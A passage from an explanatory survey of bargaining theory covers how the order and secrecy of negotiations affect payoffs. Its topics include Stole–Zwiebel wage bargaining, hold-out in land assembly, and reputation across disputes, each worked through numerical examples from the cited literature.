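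The proof covers only outcomes in which the firm and the workers agree without delay. Brügemann and colleagues found that outcomes with delay are also possible in some cases. The game is still closer to real wage talks than two older games that also lead to Shapley values. In Faruk Gul's game, a worker may buy a colleague's labor and resell it to the firm. In Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell's game, a worker may propose wages for all the others.

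Keeping the terms of each deal private is another way to remove the first worker's advantage. In *Bilateral Bargaining with Externalities*, de Fontenay and Gans (2014) analyzed talks between pairs in a network. A simple case is a firm and its workers. In their model, only the two parties to a deal know its terms, but everyone learns when a pair's talks break down, and a breakdown reopens the other deals.

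The second worker must now guess the first worker's wage. De Fontenay and Gans assume passive beliefs, meaning that someone who receives an unexpected offer keeps the same beliefs about the deals they can't see. A second worker who expects the first to earn 4.67 therefore holds out for half of 14 − 4.67, which is also 4.67, even if the firm has secretly paid the first worker more. An extra dollar for the first worker now costs the firm a full dollar, so the first worker also settles for 4.67.

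In a 2007 version of the paper, de Fontenay and Gans had already noted that Stole and Zwiebel's Theorem 2 needs wages to be private and beliefs to take a specific form. They also acknowledged the weakness of passive beliefs. A worker who gets a surprisingly low offer from a firm known to be rational might well suspect that a colleague has already secured a high wage. Passive beliefs are easier to defend if the firm sends a different delegate to each negotiation, since a strange offer from one delegate then reveals little about the other negotiations. But Brügemann and colleagues (2015) point out in an earlier version of their paper that it is hard to imagine a firm keeping its wage negotiators from speaking to each other.

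The result for private talks also holds when the partners affect each other and negotiate quantities, provided nobody would gain by provoking a breakdown. Each pair chooses the quantity that is best for the two of them, taking all other deals as given, so the order no longer changes the quantities. They are the same as in the simultaneous talks of the third section. For retailers whose products work together, privacy therefore also lowers the total, which was smaller in simultaneous talks than in either order.

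### What survives of the original theory

The error does not affect Stole and Zwiebel's Theorem 1, which describes the wages that nobody wants to renegotiate, or Theorem 4, which shows that these wages are Shapley values. Only the claim that the queue game leads to these wages is wrong. The Rolodex game can replace the queue game, so models can still use Shapley values for wages.

The theory's best-known consequence also still holds: firms that bargain with each worker hire more people than they would at a fixed market wage. Stole and Zwiebel illustrate this with a firm that produces 6 with one worker and 7 with two, while each worker could earn 2 elsewhere. At a fixed wage of 2, the firm would hire one worker and make a profit of 4. If it has to bargain with that worker, the worker gets 4 and the firm keeps 2. With a second worker, the firm would lose less output if either one left, so the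 Shapley wages fall to 2.33 each and the firm's profit rises to 2.33.

In the queue game, the wages are 2.5 and 2.25 and the profit is 2.25, so the firm again hires two workers. The second worker adds only 1 to output and gives up a job worth 2, and the firm hires that worker only so that it can pay the first one less.

Brügemann and colleagues found that, if hiring is free, a firm hires even more workers in the queue game than with Shapley values. In one of their examples, each worker could earn 0.4 elsewhere, and output is the number of workers raised to the power 2/3. The last column of the table adds a small hiring cost, which the firm pays before wage talks begin.

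| Wage rule | Workers hired if hiring is free | Profit if hiring is free | Workers hired at a cost of 0.01 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage of 0.4 | 5 | 0.924 | 4 |
| Shapley values | 8 | 0.741 | 7 |
| Queue game | 11 | 0.530 | 5 |

When hiring is free, the firm hires anyone who adds to its profit, however little. In the queue game, its profit is low to begin with, so more workers would add to it. But the firm keeps only 1/2^n of the gains from the n-th worker, and the last five hires together raise its profit by less than 1 per cent. If hiring each worker costs one fortieth of the outside wage, the firm stops at five, because the sixth worker and any later one would add less than that to its profit. It then hires fewer workers than with Shapley values, but still more than at the fixed wage.

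The hiring cost also makes pay unequal again. With free hiring and 11 workers, almost nothing is left to share, and everyone earns close to 0.4. With the hiring cost and five workers, the first earns 0.61 and the last 0.41.

Over-hiring may disappear if the firm and its workers deal with each other repeatedly. *A Theory of the Firm with Non-Binding Employment Contracts* (Wolinsky, 2000) studies a firm whose workforce changes over time. In the equilibrium where behavior stays the same from period to period, the firm hires too many workers and pays them only what they could earn elsewhere. In the equilibrium most profitable for the firm, employment is nearly efficient and workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

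The correction matters more for another of Stole and Zwiebel's predictions, that a firm should prefer separate talks to a union if each additional worker adds less to output than the one before. In the example with outputs of 12 and 20, a union that could withdraw both workers would get half of the 20 and leave the firm with 10. With Shapley values, the firm gets 10.67 from separate talks, so it would rather avoid the union. In the queue game, it gets only 9.5 from separate talks, so it would rather deal with the union. The first worker would prefer separate talks, earning 7 in them instead of 5 as a union member.

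### Reopening a deal without a breakdown

Stole and Zwiebel's stable wages and their queue game rest on different rules about when people can reopen a deal. In the queue game, a deal lapses only if someone leaves. Once the second worker has signed, the firm can't reopen the first worker's wage of 7 while both are still there.

Suppose the firm could call the first worker back at that point. With the second wage at 3.5 and a fallback of 6, the firm and the first worker would have 20 − 3.5 − 6 = 10.5 to share, and an equal split would cut the first wage from 7 to 5.25. The second worker could then reopen the talks and get half of 14 − 5.25, or 4.38. Further rounds would move both wages toward 4.67. This calculation assumes that each pair takes the other wage as given and doesn't look ahead to the next round. Stole and Zwiebel make the same assumption without deriving it from an explicit game.

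The right to renegotiate while everyone is still there thus removes the advantage of going first, whereas a rule that reopens deals only after a breakdown creates much of that advantage. If terms are private and beliefs are passive, the parties don't need either right. De Fontenay and Gans show that the parties get the same payoffs from binding contracts that set terms for every group of partners who might remain. In the example, each worker's contract would pay 4.67 if both stay and 6 if the other leaves.

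## Whether every partner is needed, and when payment falls due

The firm in the last section could produce something with one worker, but a railway company has little use for half a route. Buyers face the same difficulty when they collect plots for one building or patents for one product. Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta (2009), in *Transparency, Complementarity and Holdout*, describe the common fear that each seller will refuse to trade until the others have sold, because the buyer then has more to gain from the last deal and the remaining seller can claim a larger share. Economists call this hold-out. Many countries let the government force owners to sell land for public purposes, presumably to prevent hold-out. The state government of West Bengal, for example, used an 1894 law to acquire land for a car factory at Singur.

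However, selling last is an advantage only if the buyer can't get back what it has paid the others.

### One project, two kinds of contract

Suppose a buyer needs two plots for a project worth 100. One plot alone is worthless to the buyer, and neither seller has any other use for the land. The strong seller has a bargaining power of 0.8 and the weak seller 0.2. The buyer bargains with each seller once. Under binding payment, the buyer pays on signing and loses the money if it doesn't get the other plot. Under a contingent contract, the buyer pays only if it gets both plots.

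If payment is binding and the buyer bargains with the strong seller first, the buyer has already paid for the first plot by the time they meet the weak seller. The second plot then adds 100, whatever the first one cost, so the weak seller gets 20 and the buyer keeps 80. The buyer and the strong seller foresee this, so they bargain over only 80. The strong seller gets 64 and the buyer gets 16.

Now suppose the buyer has only promised the strong seller a payment of p, and owes nothing if the talk with the weak seller fails. A deal with the weak seller then adds only 100 − p, of which the weak seller gets a fifth and the buyer keeps 0.8(100 − p). Under the weighted Nash rule, the first talk sets p to maximise p^0.8 × [0.8(100 − p)]^0.2, which gives p = 80. The weak seller gets 4 of the remaining 20 and the buyer keeps 16.

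| Payment | First talk | Strong seller gets | Weak seller gets | Buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | Strong seller | 64 | 20 | 16 |
| Binding | Weak seller | 80 | 4 | 16 |
| Contingent | Strong seller | 80 | 4 | 16 |
| Contingent | Weak seller | 64 | 20 | 16 |

One seller always bargains over the full 100, and the other over what is left. With binding payment, the last seller bargains over the full amount, because earlier payments no longer affect what the buyer gains by finishing. With contingent payment, the first seller bargains over the full amount, and the last over what remains. If the strong seller goes first here, an extra dollar for that seller costs the buyer only 80 cents, because the weak seller loses the other 20. The first worker in the queue in the last section had the same advantage.

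The buyer's 16 is 100 multiplied by 0.2 and 0.8, the shares it keeps when bargaining with each seller. The product is the same in either order. With binding payment, this is the general indifference formula with both single values set to zero.

The contingent contract here fixes only a price. If the first seller could also pay the buyer at signing, the buyer would do better to start with the weaker seller, as in Marx and Shaffer's model. The weak seller could pay 80 at once in return for 100 when the project goes ahead, while the strong seller would pay only 20. But few landowners would trust the buyer with 80 before the project existed.

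### Land that its owners would rather keep

In the cases so far, every project goes ahead, and hold-out only moves money between the sellers. Miceli and Segerson (2011), in *Sequential Bargaining, Land Assembly, and the Holdout Problem*, show that hold-out can also stop projects if the land has some value to its owners. They assume binding sales and equal bargaining power.

Suppose each of the two plots is worth 30 to its owner and nothing to the buyer on its own. In the last negotiation, a sale creates a surplus of 70, and the buyer keeps half, or 35. Subtracting the 30 that the first plot is worth to its owner leaves 5 for the buyer and the first owner to share. The prices are 32.5 for the first plot and 65 for the second, and the buyer gains 2.5. If each plot were worth 35 to its owner, the buyer would keep only 32.5 from the last negotiation, too little to pay the first owner. The buyer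 would not begin, although the project would create a gain of 30.

The loss grows quickly with the number of plots. If single plots are useless to the buyer, Miceli and Segerson's formula implies that a project needing n identical plots goes ahead only if it is worth at least 2^n − 1 times what one plot is worth to its owner. That minimum is 31 times for five plots and 1,023 times for ten. If a single plot were worth as much to the buyer as to its owner, every worthwhile project would go ahead. The buyer could then stop halfway without owning land worth less to it than to the seller.

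A right to cancel earlier purchases also solves the problem, as do options to buy at a fixed price. Miceli and Segerson find that the buyer and the two sellers then share the gain equally, so each gains 10 in the example with plots worth 35. They solve for the two prices together, which removes any advantage from bargaining first. The project still goes ahead if the first seller anticipates the second negotiation, as in the 100-point project, but that seller then gains 15, while the buyer and the second seller gain 7.5 each.

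Miceli and Segerson also warn that a buyer who spends money on plans before the talks will spend too little, because it has to share the benefit with the sellers. Their calculation assumes final sales, although they present this problem as a risk of giving up final sales. With two sellers and final sales, the buyer keeps a quarter of any increase in the project's value. By Miceli and Segerson's own formula, it would keep a third with the right to cancel, so it would spend more on plans.

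When the owners value their plots differently, the buyer is no longer indifferent to the order. Suppose all parties are equally strong bargainers, and the plots are worth 10 and 30 to their owners. The next table shows how much each person gains compared with keeping their land or money.

| Payment | First talk | Buyer gains | 10-owner gains | 30-owner gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | 10-owner | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35 |
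| Binding | 30-owner | 7.5 | 45 | 7.5 |
| Contingent | 10-owner | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Contingent | 30-owner | 15 | 15 | 30 |

With binding payment, the buyer should start with the owner who values their land less. Each owner's value is a cost that the parties must cover before they have anything to share. The buyer bears half of this cost in the first talk. It also bears half in the last talk, but that reduces the gain it can share with the first seller, who therefore bears half of the buyer's loss. The buyer ends up bearing only a quarter of the last owner's value, compared with half of the first owner's.

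The indifference result in the second section holds even when suppliers can earn something elsewhere, but only if each product is still worth buying on its own. Here, a buyer whose first negotiation fails buys nothing from the other owner either. With contingent contracts, the buyer never has to pay for a useless plot, and the indifference result holds again.

The order can even determine whether either owner sells. Suppose the more expensive plot were worth 48 to its owner instead of 30. A buyer who started with that plot would expect to keep only 45 from the second negotiation, so it could not pay the 48 the first owner would need. If the buyer started with the owner whose plot is worth 10, it would buy both plots and gain 8.

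### Sellers who can refuse and wait

In these examples, a seller who refuses loses the sale, but a landowner can usually refuse today and negotiate again next month. In *Delay in Multilateral Bargaining under Complete Information*, Cai (2000) studied a buyer who must reach a deal with every seller. The buyer bargains with them one at a time, with no final round, and pays cash as soon as each one agrees. The sellers are alike and the order of the talks is fixed, so Cai does not ask whom the buyer should approach first.

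The timing of agreement changes. Once only one seller remains, the two sides haggle as in Rubinstein's model, and patient players split the 100 almost equally. Every seller would like to be the last one left, and a seller who refuses now may get that position later. Cai found that patient players can take a long time to agree, and that the possible delay grows quickly with the number of sellers. With many sellers, they may never agree. In the one-visit version, by contrast, the buyer and two sellers whose land has no other use always complete the project at once.

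In a 2003 paper, *Inefficient Markov perfect equilibria in multilateral bargaining*, Cai found that some equilibria involve wasteful delay even when the buyer promises payments that fall due only when production begins. In this model, the buyer can also move back and forth between sellers to play them off against each other, so the order in which they agree is not fixed. The longest possible delay grows roughly with the square of the number of players. According to Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta, the buyer's payoff in the model falls close to zero when there are many sellers.

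Xiao (2018), in *Bargaining orders in a multi-person bargaining game*, studied sellers of different sizes and did not fix the order in advance. If the talks have a deadline, there is only one equilibrium outcome, in which the buyer purchases from the smallest seller first and the largest last. The same is true without a deadline if the sellers' sizes differ enough. An earlier version, Xiao (2012), let the buyer choose the order and found that it goes from smallest to largest if it can commit to an order in advance, and also if it can't, provided the sellers differ enough.

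Xiao also calls these sizes bargaining strengths, while Maurya takes them to be what the objects are worth to the sellers. The choice of reading affects whether the buyer cares about the order. In the 100-point project, the sellers differed only in their chance of making a final offer, and the buyer got 16 in either order. In the example of the 10-owner and the 30-owner, they differed in what they gave up by selling, and the buyer preferred to start with the 10-owner. Xiao's buyer also pays cash whether or not the other deals succeed, as Krasteva and Yildirim note. When the buyer pays this way and the sellers give up different amounts, the buyer prefers one order even if nobody can return to a failed negotiation.

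The chance to return matters most when the sellers are similar. Xiao found that in this case, if there is no last date, there may be several equilibrium outcomes with different orders. The example suggests why. With equal bargaining power and one visit each, the better order is worth a quarter of the difference between the sellers' values, which is 5 when the values are 10 and 30 but 0.5 when they are 19 and 21. A buyer with so little at stake will readily turn to the other seller if one refuses to go first, so either seller can successfully refuse if everyone expects it.

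Sarkar (2016), in *Bargaining order and delays in multilateral bargaining with heterogeneous sellers*, finds a similar preference in a model that fixes each of the two possible orders in advance and compares them. A buyer needs one object from each of two sellers and exchanges offers and counteroffers with them. The talks can go on without limit, so a refusal is not final. The buyer prefers to start with the seller who values their own object less if the players are fairly impatient or the sellers' valuations are far enough apart.

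If the sellers' valuations are far apart, starting with the lower-valuation seller leads to a single, efficient outcome. If they are close, long delays may occur even in this order. Starting with the higher-valuation seller can be wasteful even when the players are extremely impatient, so sellers waiting to be last cannot fully explain the waste. Maurya and Sarkar (2013) found one exception to the buyer's preference in an earlier version, *Bargaining order and delays in multilateral bargaining with asymmetric sellers*. It occurs in an equilibrium where the buyer and the lower-valuation seller both bargain in a way that keeps them from agreeing.

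### Objects that are worth more to the buyer

Maurya concludes that the buyer usually prefers to start with the object it values more on its own. This sounds like the opposite of Sarkar's conclusion but does not directly contradict it, because Maurya's valuations are the buyer's, and the sellers have no use for the objects. The buyer values the pair at 100, and only one of the objects is worth anything to it alone.

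The buyer makes an offer to one seller, who can accept it or name a price in the next period. If the buyer refuses that price, it switches to the other seller in the following period. The talks can continue forever. The buyer pays as soon as a seller accepts and, if the object is useful alone, starts to benefit from it at once. The next table gives the buyer's payoff for two sets of values, calculated from Maurya's formulas.

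| Better object alone | Loss from waiting one period | Who refuses to sell first | Buyer starts with better object | Buyer starts with other object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10% | Nobody | 34.1 | 32.4 |
| 5 | 5% | Nobody | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 5% | Owner of the other object | 13.8 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 5% | Owner of the better object | 11.9 | 13.1 |

The last three rows show different equilibria of the same market. In the bottom row, the owner of the better object refuses to sell first. Starting with that owner would waste two periods, so the buyer prefers to start with the other object.

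The buyer does better in this market if everyone knows that one particular seller will never go first. When either seller might go first, each can refuse the buyer's opening offer and expect to become the last seller three periods later, so the buyer has to offer as much as waiting is worth. If one seller is known to hold out, the other can't expect to become the last seller and accepts a lower price.

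Holding out is worthwhile only if the objects are worth little separately. When waiting costs almost nothing and the better object is worth 60 alone, its owner bargains over about 80 by selling first and 100 by selling last. The other owner bargains over about 50 by selling first and 40 by selling last. If the better object is worth 5 alone, both owners bargain over much more by selling last, about 100 instead of 52.5 for the better object and 95 instead of 50 for the other. Equilibria that favor different orders exist only if the better object is worth less than a quarter of the pair and one period's delay costs less than about 9 per cent.

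In this model, the buyer prefers one order to the other because waiting causes a loss. In all five equilibria that Maurya describes, the difference between the two orders disappears as that loss shrinks to zero. The buyer's preference for the better object may therefore be clear in theory but worth very little to a buyer who can exchange several offers in a week.

### When one seller is spare

A buyer who needs only some of the plots on offer is in a different position. Suppose three sellers have equal bargaining power and no use for their land, and the project is worth 100. The buyer visits each seller at most once and pays on signing.

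| Plots the project needs | First seller gets | Second seller gets | Third seller gets | Buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 12.5 | 25 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Any two | 25 | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| The first seller's and one other | 37.5 | 25 | 0 | 37.5 |
| The second seller's and one other | 12.5 | 50 | 0 | 37.5 |
| The third seller's and one other | 12.5 | 0 | 50 | 37.5 |

If the project needs all three plots, the last seller gets half the project's value. If any two plots are enough, the last seller gets nothing, because the buyer would visit that seller only after an earlier negotiation had failed. But a seller whose plot is indispensable still gains by waiting, getting 37.5 by going first and 50 by going second or third. The buyer again gets the same amount wherever that seller comes in the order.

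*Bargaining for Assembly* (Sarkar and Gupta, 2022) studies larger versions of this problem, in which a buyer needs a chain of connected plots. Each plot is drawn as a point, and two points are joined if the buyer can use those plots together. A seller is critical if every affordable chain of the required length includes that seller's plot. In the model, the buyer makes offers to all the sellers at once, and the sellers reply with their own prices in the next period. The buyer pays each seller as soon as they agree and can keep bargaining with the rest.

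Suppose a road is worth 100, and two separate routes would each cost their owners 40 in lost land. If the buyer is patient enough, it can get the whole surplus of 60 within two periods, because the owners on each route undercut those on the other. If the second route would instead cost its owners 55, the buyer can get at most 100 − 55 = 45.

The buyer does much worse if every route crosses the same plot, which makes that plot's owner a critical seller. With one critical seller, the buyer can get at most 1/(1 + d) of the surplus, where d is the value today of a dollar paid one period later. This is slightly more than half if the players are patient. With two or more critical sellers, the limit is (1 − d)/(1 + d), or about 0.5 per cent at d = 0.99. Adding another route therefore helps only if it avoids the plots the buyer could not do without.

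The buyer can do much better against critical sellers if it can credibly walk away. Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta use the same kind of simultaneous offers but let the buyer quit for a fallback payoff, which may be tiny. Even if the buyer needs every seller, it can then get almost half of the project's value, provided the sellers see all its offers (secret offers lead to a breakdown). The buyer offers everyone nothing. All but one accept, because they know the buyer would quit if two or more sellers remained, and the last one then sells for about half of the project's value.

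If the buyer can build a smaller project without the last plot, and that project is worth more than half of the full one, there is an equilibrium in which the buyer gets everything. The last seller can't hold out for much against a buyer who is ready to start building.

These two models do not impose an order of negotiation, and Sarkar and Gupta question why a buyer would accept one. Buying ten plots one at a time takes at least ten periods, and they argue that a rational buyer would avoid this delay unless it had a limited budget in each period or had to deal with different levels of a supply chain.

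Paying early can also have the opposite effect when the bargainer doesn't need every partner. Money already spent strengthens the remaining seller's bargaining position against a buyer who needs every plot, but in Chen and Zápal's model, where a leader needs only some of the votes, it makes the leader's threat to buy from someone else more credible.

However, sellers may not compete even when the buyer doesn't need all of them. In an example from Sarkar and Gupta, two sellers have identical plots and the buyer needs only one. If the sellers are patient enough, each can ask for slightly more than half of the surplus, and the buyer picks one at random. Neither undercuts the other, because the other would respond by offering to sell at cost in the next period.

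## What partners know about the order

In the two-plot project worth 100, the last seller could ask for more because the buyer had already paid for the other plot and the seller knew it. A buyer who hid the first purchase would reduce that advantage. Partners may also learn something from the order itself, such as which plot the buyer values most.

### Keeping the order secret

Suppose again that one plot alone is useless, the sellers have no other use for their land, and the buyer meets each seller once and pays on signing. In each negotiation, each side has an even chance of making the final offer. If the order is public, the second seller asks for 100 when making the offer, so the buyer expects to pay 50 for the second plot and will pay at most 50 for the first. The buyer keeps 25 on average.

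Suppose the buyer tosses a coin to decide whom to visit first, and neither seller can find out the result. A seller who asks 100 makes a sale only if the other plot is already sold, and so earns 50 on average. The seller could instead ask p, the highest price that a buyer with no plot yet would accept. That buyer expects to pay p/2 for the other plot, so it will pay up to 100 − p/2 for this one. If both sellers ask the same price, p = 100 − p/2, which makes p about 66.7. Both sellers prefer a certain 66.7 to an even chance of 100.

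| Order | First seller gets | Second seller gets | Buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Secret and random | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

The second seller loses 16.7 because asking for the full 100 has become too risky. The buyer and the first seller share that amount equally.

Noe and Wang (2004), in *Fooling All of the People Some of the Time*, studied this strategy in a more general model. They found that when the sellers' goods are highly complementary and the order is confidential, there are equilibria in which the buyer picks the order at random and no value is lost. The buyer can do better in these equilibria than in public negotiations or in equilibria with a predictable order. Strong complementarity matters because it makes the second seller's information valuable. If each plot were worth 50 alone, either owner could charge at most 50 whether or not the other had sold,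 so the buyer would gain nothing by hiding the order.

In the example, no order would stay predictable if it were secret. Suppose the sellers expected the buyer to start with the northern plot. The northern owner would ask 50 and the southern owner 100. If the buyer secretly went south first, half the time it would have to give up. The other half, it would get the southern plot for nothing and the northern one for 25 on average. Going south first would therefore be worth 37.5 on average, compared with 25 for keeping to the expected order, so the sellers would stop expecting that order.

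The coin need not be fair, because both sellers keep asking 66.7 as long as neither is more than two thirds likely to come second. If the sellers have bargaining powers of 0.8 and 0.2, as in the last section, secrecy raises the buyer's payoff from 16 to 19, but the buyer must start with the weak seller between 76 and 95 per cent of the time. The weak seller's safe price is only 23.8, so that seller would gamble on asking 100 if it had much chance of coming second.

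Noe and Wang also found that the buyer's best level of uncertainty falls as the sellers' combined bargaining power rises. The example doesn't reproduce this result. Its buyer gets the same payoff from any odds in the permitted range, and when the sellers are equally strong, that range narrows towards even odds as their power grows. The result must therefore depend on features of Noe and Wang's model that the example leaves out.

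A later study, *On the role of confidentiality and deadlines in bilateral negotiations*, finds that when goods are complements, secrecy is most useful to the buyer if the sellers are strong, their offers expire quickly or the goods are only weak complements. In those cases the sellers have trouble setting prices that fit together, and not knowing what the buyer already owns makes this harder. When goods are substitutes, secrecy helps only if short deadlines stop the buyer from playing one offer against the other.

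### Whether the secret would hold

In the coin-toss example, the second seller would gain 16.7 by finding out that the first had signed. The first seller already has the money and loses nothing by telling, so he could sell the second this information. But if everyone expected a leak, the buyer would pay less for the first plot, and its seller would get 25 instead of 33.3. Both the buyer and the first seller therefore want a confidentiality clause before signing, but afterwards only the buyer cares whether the seller respects it. The strategy works only if the buyer can enforce the clause or the seller values a reputation for discretion.

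A buyer might also disclose its own position. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann illustrate the general problem with disclosure using George Akerlof's remarks on car insurance. Careful drivers accept a tracking device in the hope of lower premiums, insurers conclude that the remaining drivers are worse risks, and insurance without the device becomes more and more expensive. Similarly, if buyers without a plot routinely proved that they had none, a seller would assume that a silent buyer already had one and would ask 100.

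In the example, though, no buyer has a reason to start this process. The seller already asks only what a buyer with no plot would pay, so a buyer could not lower the price by proving they had bought nothing, which is also hard to do.

Disclosure is easier and more attractive with substitutes. A shop that already stocks one brand of coffee wants the next supplier to know this, because the second brand then adds 20 instead of 80. The shop can show its contract, and a supplier who sees no contract will probably conclude that none exists.

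Many central parties could not hide the order of their negotiations. Krasteva and Yildirim assume in their land model that the order and the purchases are public, since such deals are often visible. The European Commission kept the terms of its vaccine contracts confidential but, as Münster and Reisinger note, announced the number of doses after each agreement, so later manufacturers knew who had signed and for how much vaccine. Noe and Wang's strategy would not work with such announcements, because it requires hiding whether a deal exists. In the private wage talks that restored Shapley values, hiding a deal's terms was enough. The Commission probably had little reason to hide its earlier purchases, however, since vaccines are largely substitutes.

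Secrecy about past offers can also help a central party that bargains with everyone at once. *Confidentiality and Competition in Concurrent Bargaining* (Lee, 2022) models a seller with private information who faces several competing buyers. If the seller keeps past offers confidential, buyers may risk early losses to learn more than their rivals, which can benefit the seller.

### When a hidden order leads to bad deals

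A hidden order can reduce the total gain if partners would have learned something useful from earlier refusals. *The (Mis)use of Information in Decentralised Markets* (Akkar, 2025) studies a seller who visits buyers in random order. No buyer knows how many others have already refused, and each has some private evidence about the quality of the asset.

For example, suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing to any buyer, and the seller will sell it for 40. Each buyer's evidence is right 70 per cent of the time. With one buyer, who buys only on favorable evidence, the expected total gain is 15. Adding a second buyer raises it to 17.1, because a good asset gets another chance to be sold. With ten buyers who don't know the order, it falls to 10.6.

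The reason is that when an asset is worthless, at least one of ten buyers will almost certainly have mistaken evidence in its favor. Buyers know this and allow for the average number of earlier refusals, but a buyer who is ninth in line can't tell that eight others have refused. If refusals were public, nobody would buy after the first two buyers had refused, because two unfavorable opinions and one favorable one leave the asset worth only 30 on average. The total would then stay at 17.1 however many buyers were waiting.

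Akkar proves that adding buyers eventually reduces the total unless a buyer can receive favorable evidence of unlimited strength. As the number of buyers grows, the total in the example approaches 10, the same as if nobody had any evidence. House sellers can hide refusals simply by relisting. Akkar quotes an estate agency's advice to relist a property that has been on the market too long, so that it looks new.

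### What the order tells the sellers

Noe and Wang's buyer hides what has already happened. When everyone can see the order, sellers may treat it as evidence of what the buyer privately knows. Krasteva and Yildirim (2019), in *Strategic Ignorance in Sequential Procurement*, show that the buyer can therefore benefit from knowing less. They use the model from the second section, in which two neighboring plots are worth 100 together, each is worth either nothing or 50 to the buyer on its own, and the owners name the prices.

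Suppose each plot has a 60 per cent chance of being useless on its own. If the buyer knows no more than that, the first owner learns nothing from being visited first and sees a 40 per cent chance that their plot is worth 50. An informed buyer would rather start with a plot worth 50, to protect itself against hold-up. If it always does so when the plots differ, the first plot is useless only when both are, which happens 36 per cent of the time. An owner who is visited first therefore raises their estimate of the chance that their plot is worth 50 from 40 to 64 per cent.

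The second owner can make the same calculation. Only a buyer whose first plot is useless alone will pay 100 for the second, so asking 100 would bring in 36 on average, and the second owner asks 50. The buyer no longer risks hold-up and so will pay 50 for the first plot even if it is useless alone. The first owner knows this and asks 50. The buyer gets both plots for 100 and gains nothing.

If each plot has an 80 per cent chance of being useless alone, the same reasoning helps the buyer. Both plots are useless alone 64 per cent of the time, so the second owner often still asks 100 and the first owner still has to offer a discount. With an uninformed buyer, the first owner asks 10 a quarter of the time and 50 otherwise, or 40 on average. With an informed buyer, the first owner asks 18 about 56 per cent of the time and 50 otherwise, or 32 on average.

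The table below uses the formulas in Krasteva and Yildirim's working paper to separate the benefit of choosing the order well from the effect of the owners' response. The payoffs exclude the cost of becoming informed.

| Chance that a plot is useless alone | Uninformed buyer gets | Informed buyer gets if owners keep their old prices | Informed buyer gets if owners respond | Total, uninformed | Total, informed |
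|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8 | 12.8 | 0 | 72 | 100 |
| 80% | 2 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 38 | 60.5 |

At 50 per cent or below, both owners ask 50 whatever the buyer knows. Between 50 and about 71 per cent, the buyer does better to remain uninformed. Above that level, where the chance that both plots are useless alone exceeds one half, the buyer gains from information if it is cheap enough. Information never reduces the total gain in this model, because it makes the buyer more likely to complete the project. A buyer who chooses to stay uninformed therefore protects its own payoff at the owners' expense.

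It is hard for a buyer to stay ignorant, because it can gain by secretly studying the plots once the owners believe it hasn't. In the 60 per cent case, doing so would raise its payoff from 8 to 12.8. If the study cost less than 4.8, the owners would suspect this and adjust their prices. Krasteva and Yildirim suggest that a buyer might make its ignorance believable by taking on too much other work, letting an uninformed person set the order or allowing the sellers to choose their own times. They quote a career consultant, Karen Kelsky, who says that university departments contact job candidates "more or less randomly". Candidates would then have no reason to infer anything from their interview dates.

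When information would help the buyer, though, secrecy can discourage it from studying the plots. In the 80 per cent case, being openly informed is worth 4.5 to the buyer. But if the owners can't observe whether the buyer has studied the plots, their prices don't respond to its decision, and studying them is worth at most 2.9. A buyer facing a cost of 3.5 would therefore study the plots if the owners could observe it, but would not always do so in private.

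In this model, a buyer who has studied only one plot does no better than one who has studied neither. The buyer should visit the owner of the studied plot second, because if visited first, that owner would infer that the plot was worth 50 and charge that much. Information about the order also loses its value if the buyer can name the price to even one of the owners, because starting with that owner already protects the buyer in the other negotiation.

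Such a signal is believable only if the central party would not prefer to send a false one. Chakraborty, Gupta and Harbaugh (2006) raise this issue for a seller who auctions two goods and has private information about their values. If buyers expect the better good first, the seller may be tempted to mislead them by auctioning the worse one first. Krasteva and Yildirim's buyer has less reason to mislead, because a plot worth 50 gives the buyer useful protection in the second negotiation whatever the owners believe. Krasteva and Yildirim also interpret some land-purchase data as support for starting with the more valuable plot.

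### Reputation carried into the next dispute

Partners who learn nothing from the order may still learn from how the central party behaved in an earlier negotiation. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) studies a central party in two disputes, each of which ends only when somebody gives in. Each party is either flexible or so stubborn that it never gives in, and only that party knows which. A stubborn central party is stubborn in both disputes, and everyone sees who gives in.

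Suppose that in a single dispute over 100, the side that gives in gets 30 and the other gets 70. If the central party has a 30 per cent chance of being stubborn and the partner a 10 per cent chance, the partner gives in immediately two thirds of the time. A partner who holds out is then 30 per cent likely to be stubborn, which makes it as credible as the central party. From then on, a flexible party on either side gives in at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and giving in.

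In the sequential version, the second dispute starts only when the first is over, so any delay in the first postpones both payments. The central party therefore loses more by holding out in the first dispute than it would if that dispute were the only one. If it gives in to the first partner, everyone learns that it is flexible, and it has to give in to the second at once, getting 60 in total. If the first partner gives in, the central party gets 70 and keeps its reputation for the second dispute.

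The central party loses more by waiting than it would in a single dispute, and this helps the first partner. The central party will keep waiting only if it has a better chance of winning soon, so the first partner has to give in at a faster rate than in a single dispute. But a partner who is expected to give in quickly and doesn't will soon look stubborn. The first partner can therefore begin with a weaker reputation for stubbornness and still catch up, and it needs to give in less often at the start.

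Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser fix the order of the disputes, but we can use their formulas to compare the two orders. Suppose both disputes are over 100, the central party again has a 30 per cent chance of being stubborn, and the partners have chances of 10 and 20 per cent.

| Order | Chance that the first partner gives in at once | Central party gets |
|---|---|---|
| 10% partner first | 55% | 89 |
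| 20% partner first | 24% | 76 |
| Both disputes at once | – | 100 |

The central party does better to start with the less stubborn partner. An immediate win against the first partner brings in 70 and leaves the central party's reputation intact for the harder dispute. Without one, it can expect no more than 60 from the two disputes together, however good its prospects against the second partner had been. By the same formulas, if the partners were equally stubborn but the disputes differed in size, the central party would do better to start with the larger dispute, provided the first partner would sometimes give in at once in either order.

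When the disputes are the same size, a central party that is less likely to be stubborn than either partner gets 60 in both orders. It also gets 60 if all three are equally likely to be stubborn, but the first partner then gains. If each has a 20 per cent chance of being stubborn, the central party gives in immediately 29 per cent of the time, and the first partner expects 41 instead of the 30 it would get in a separate dispute. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser describe the central party as strictly worse off in this case, but their formulas give it 60 whether or not the disputes are linked. It does lose from linking when it is initially more likely to be stubborn than either partner, as in the table, where it would get 100 from two separate disputes.

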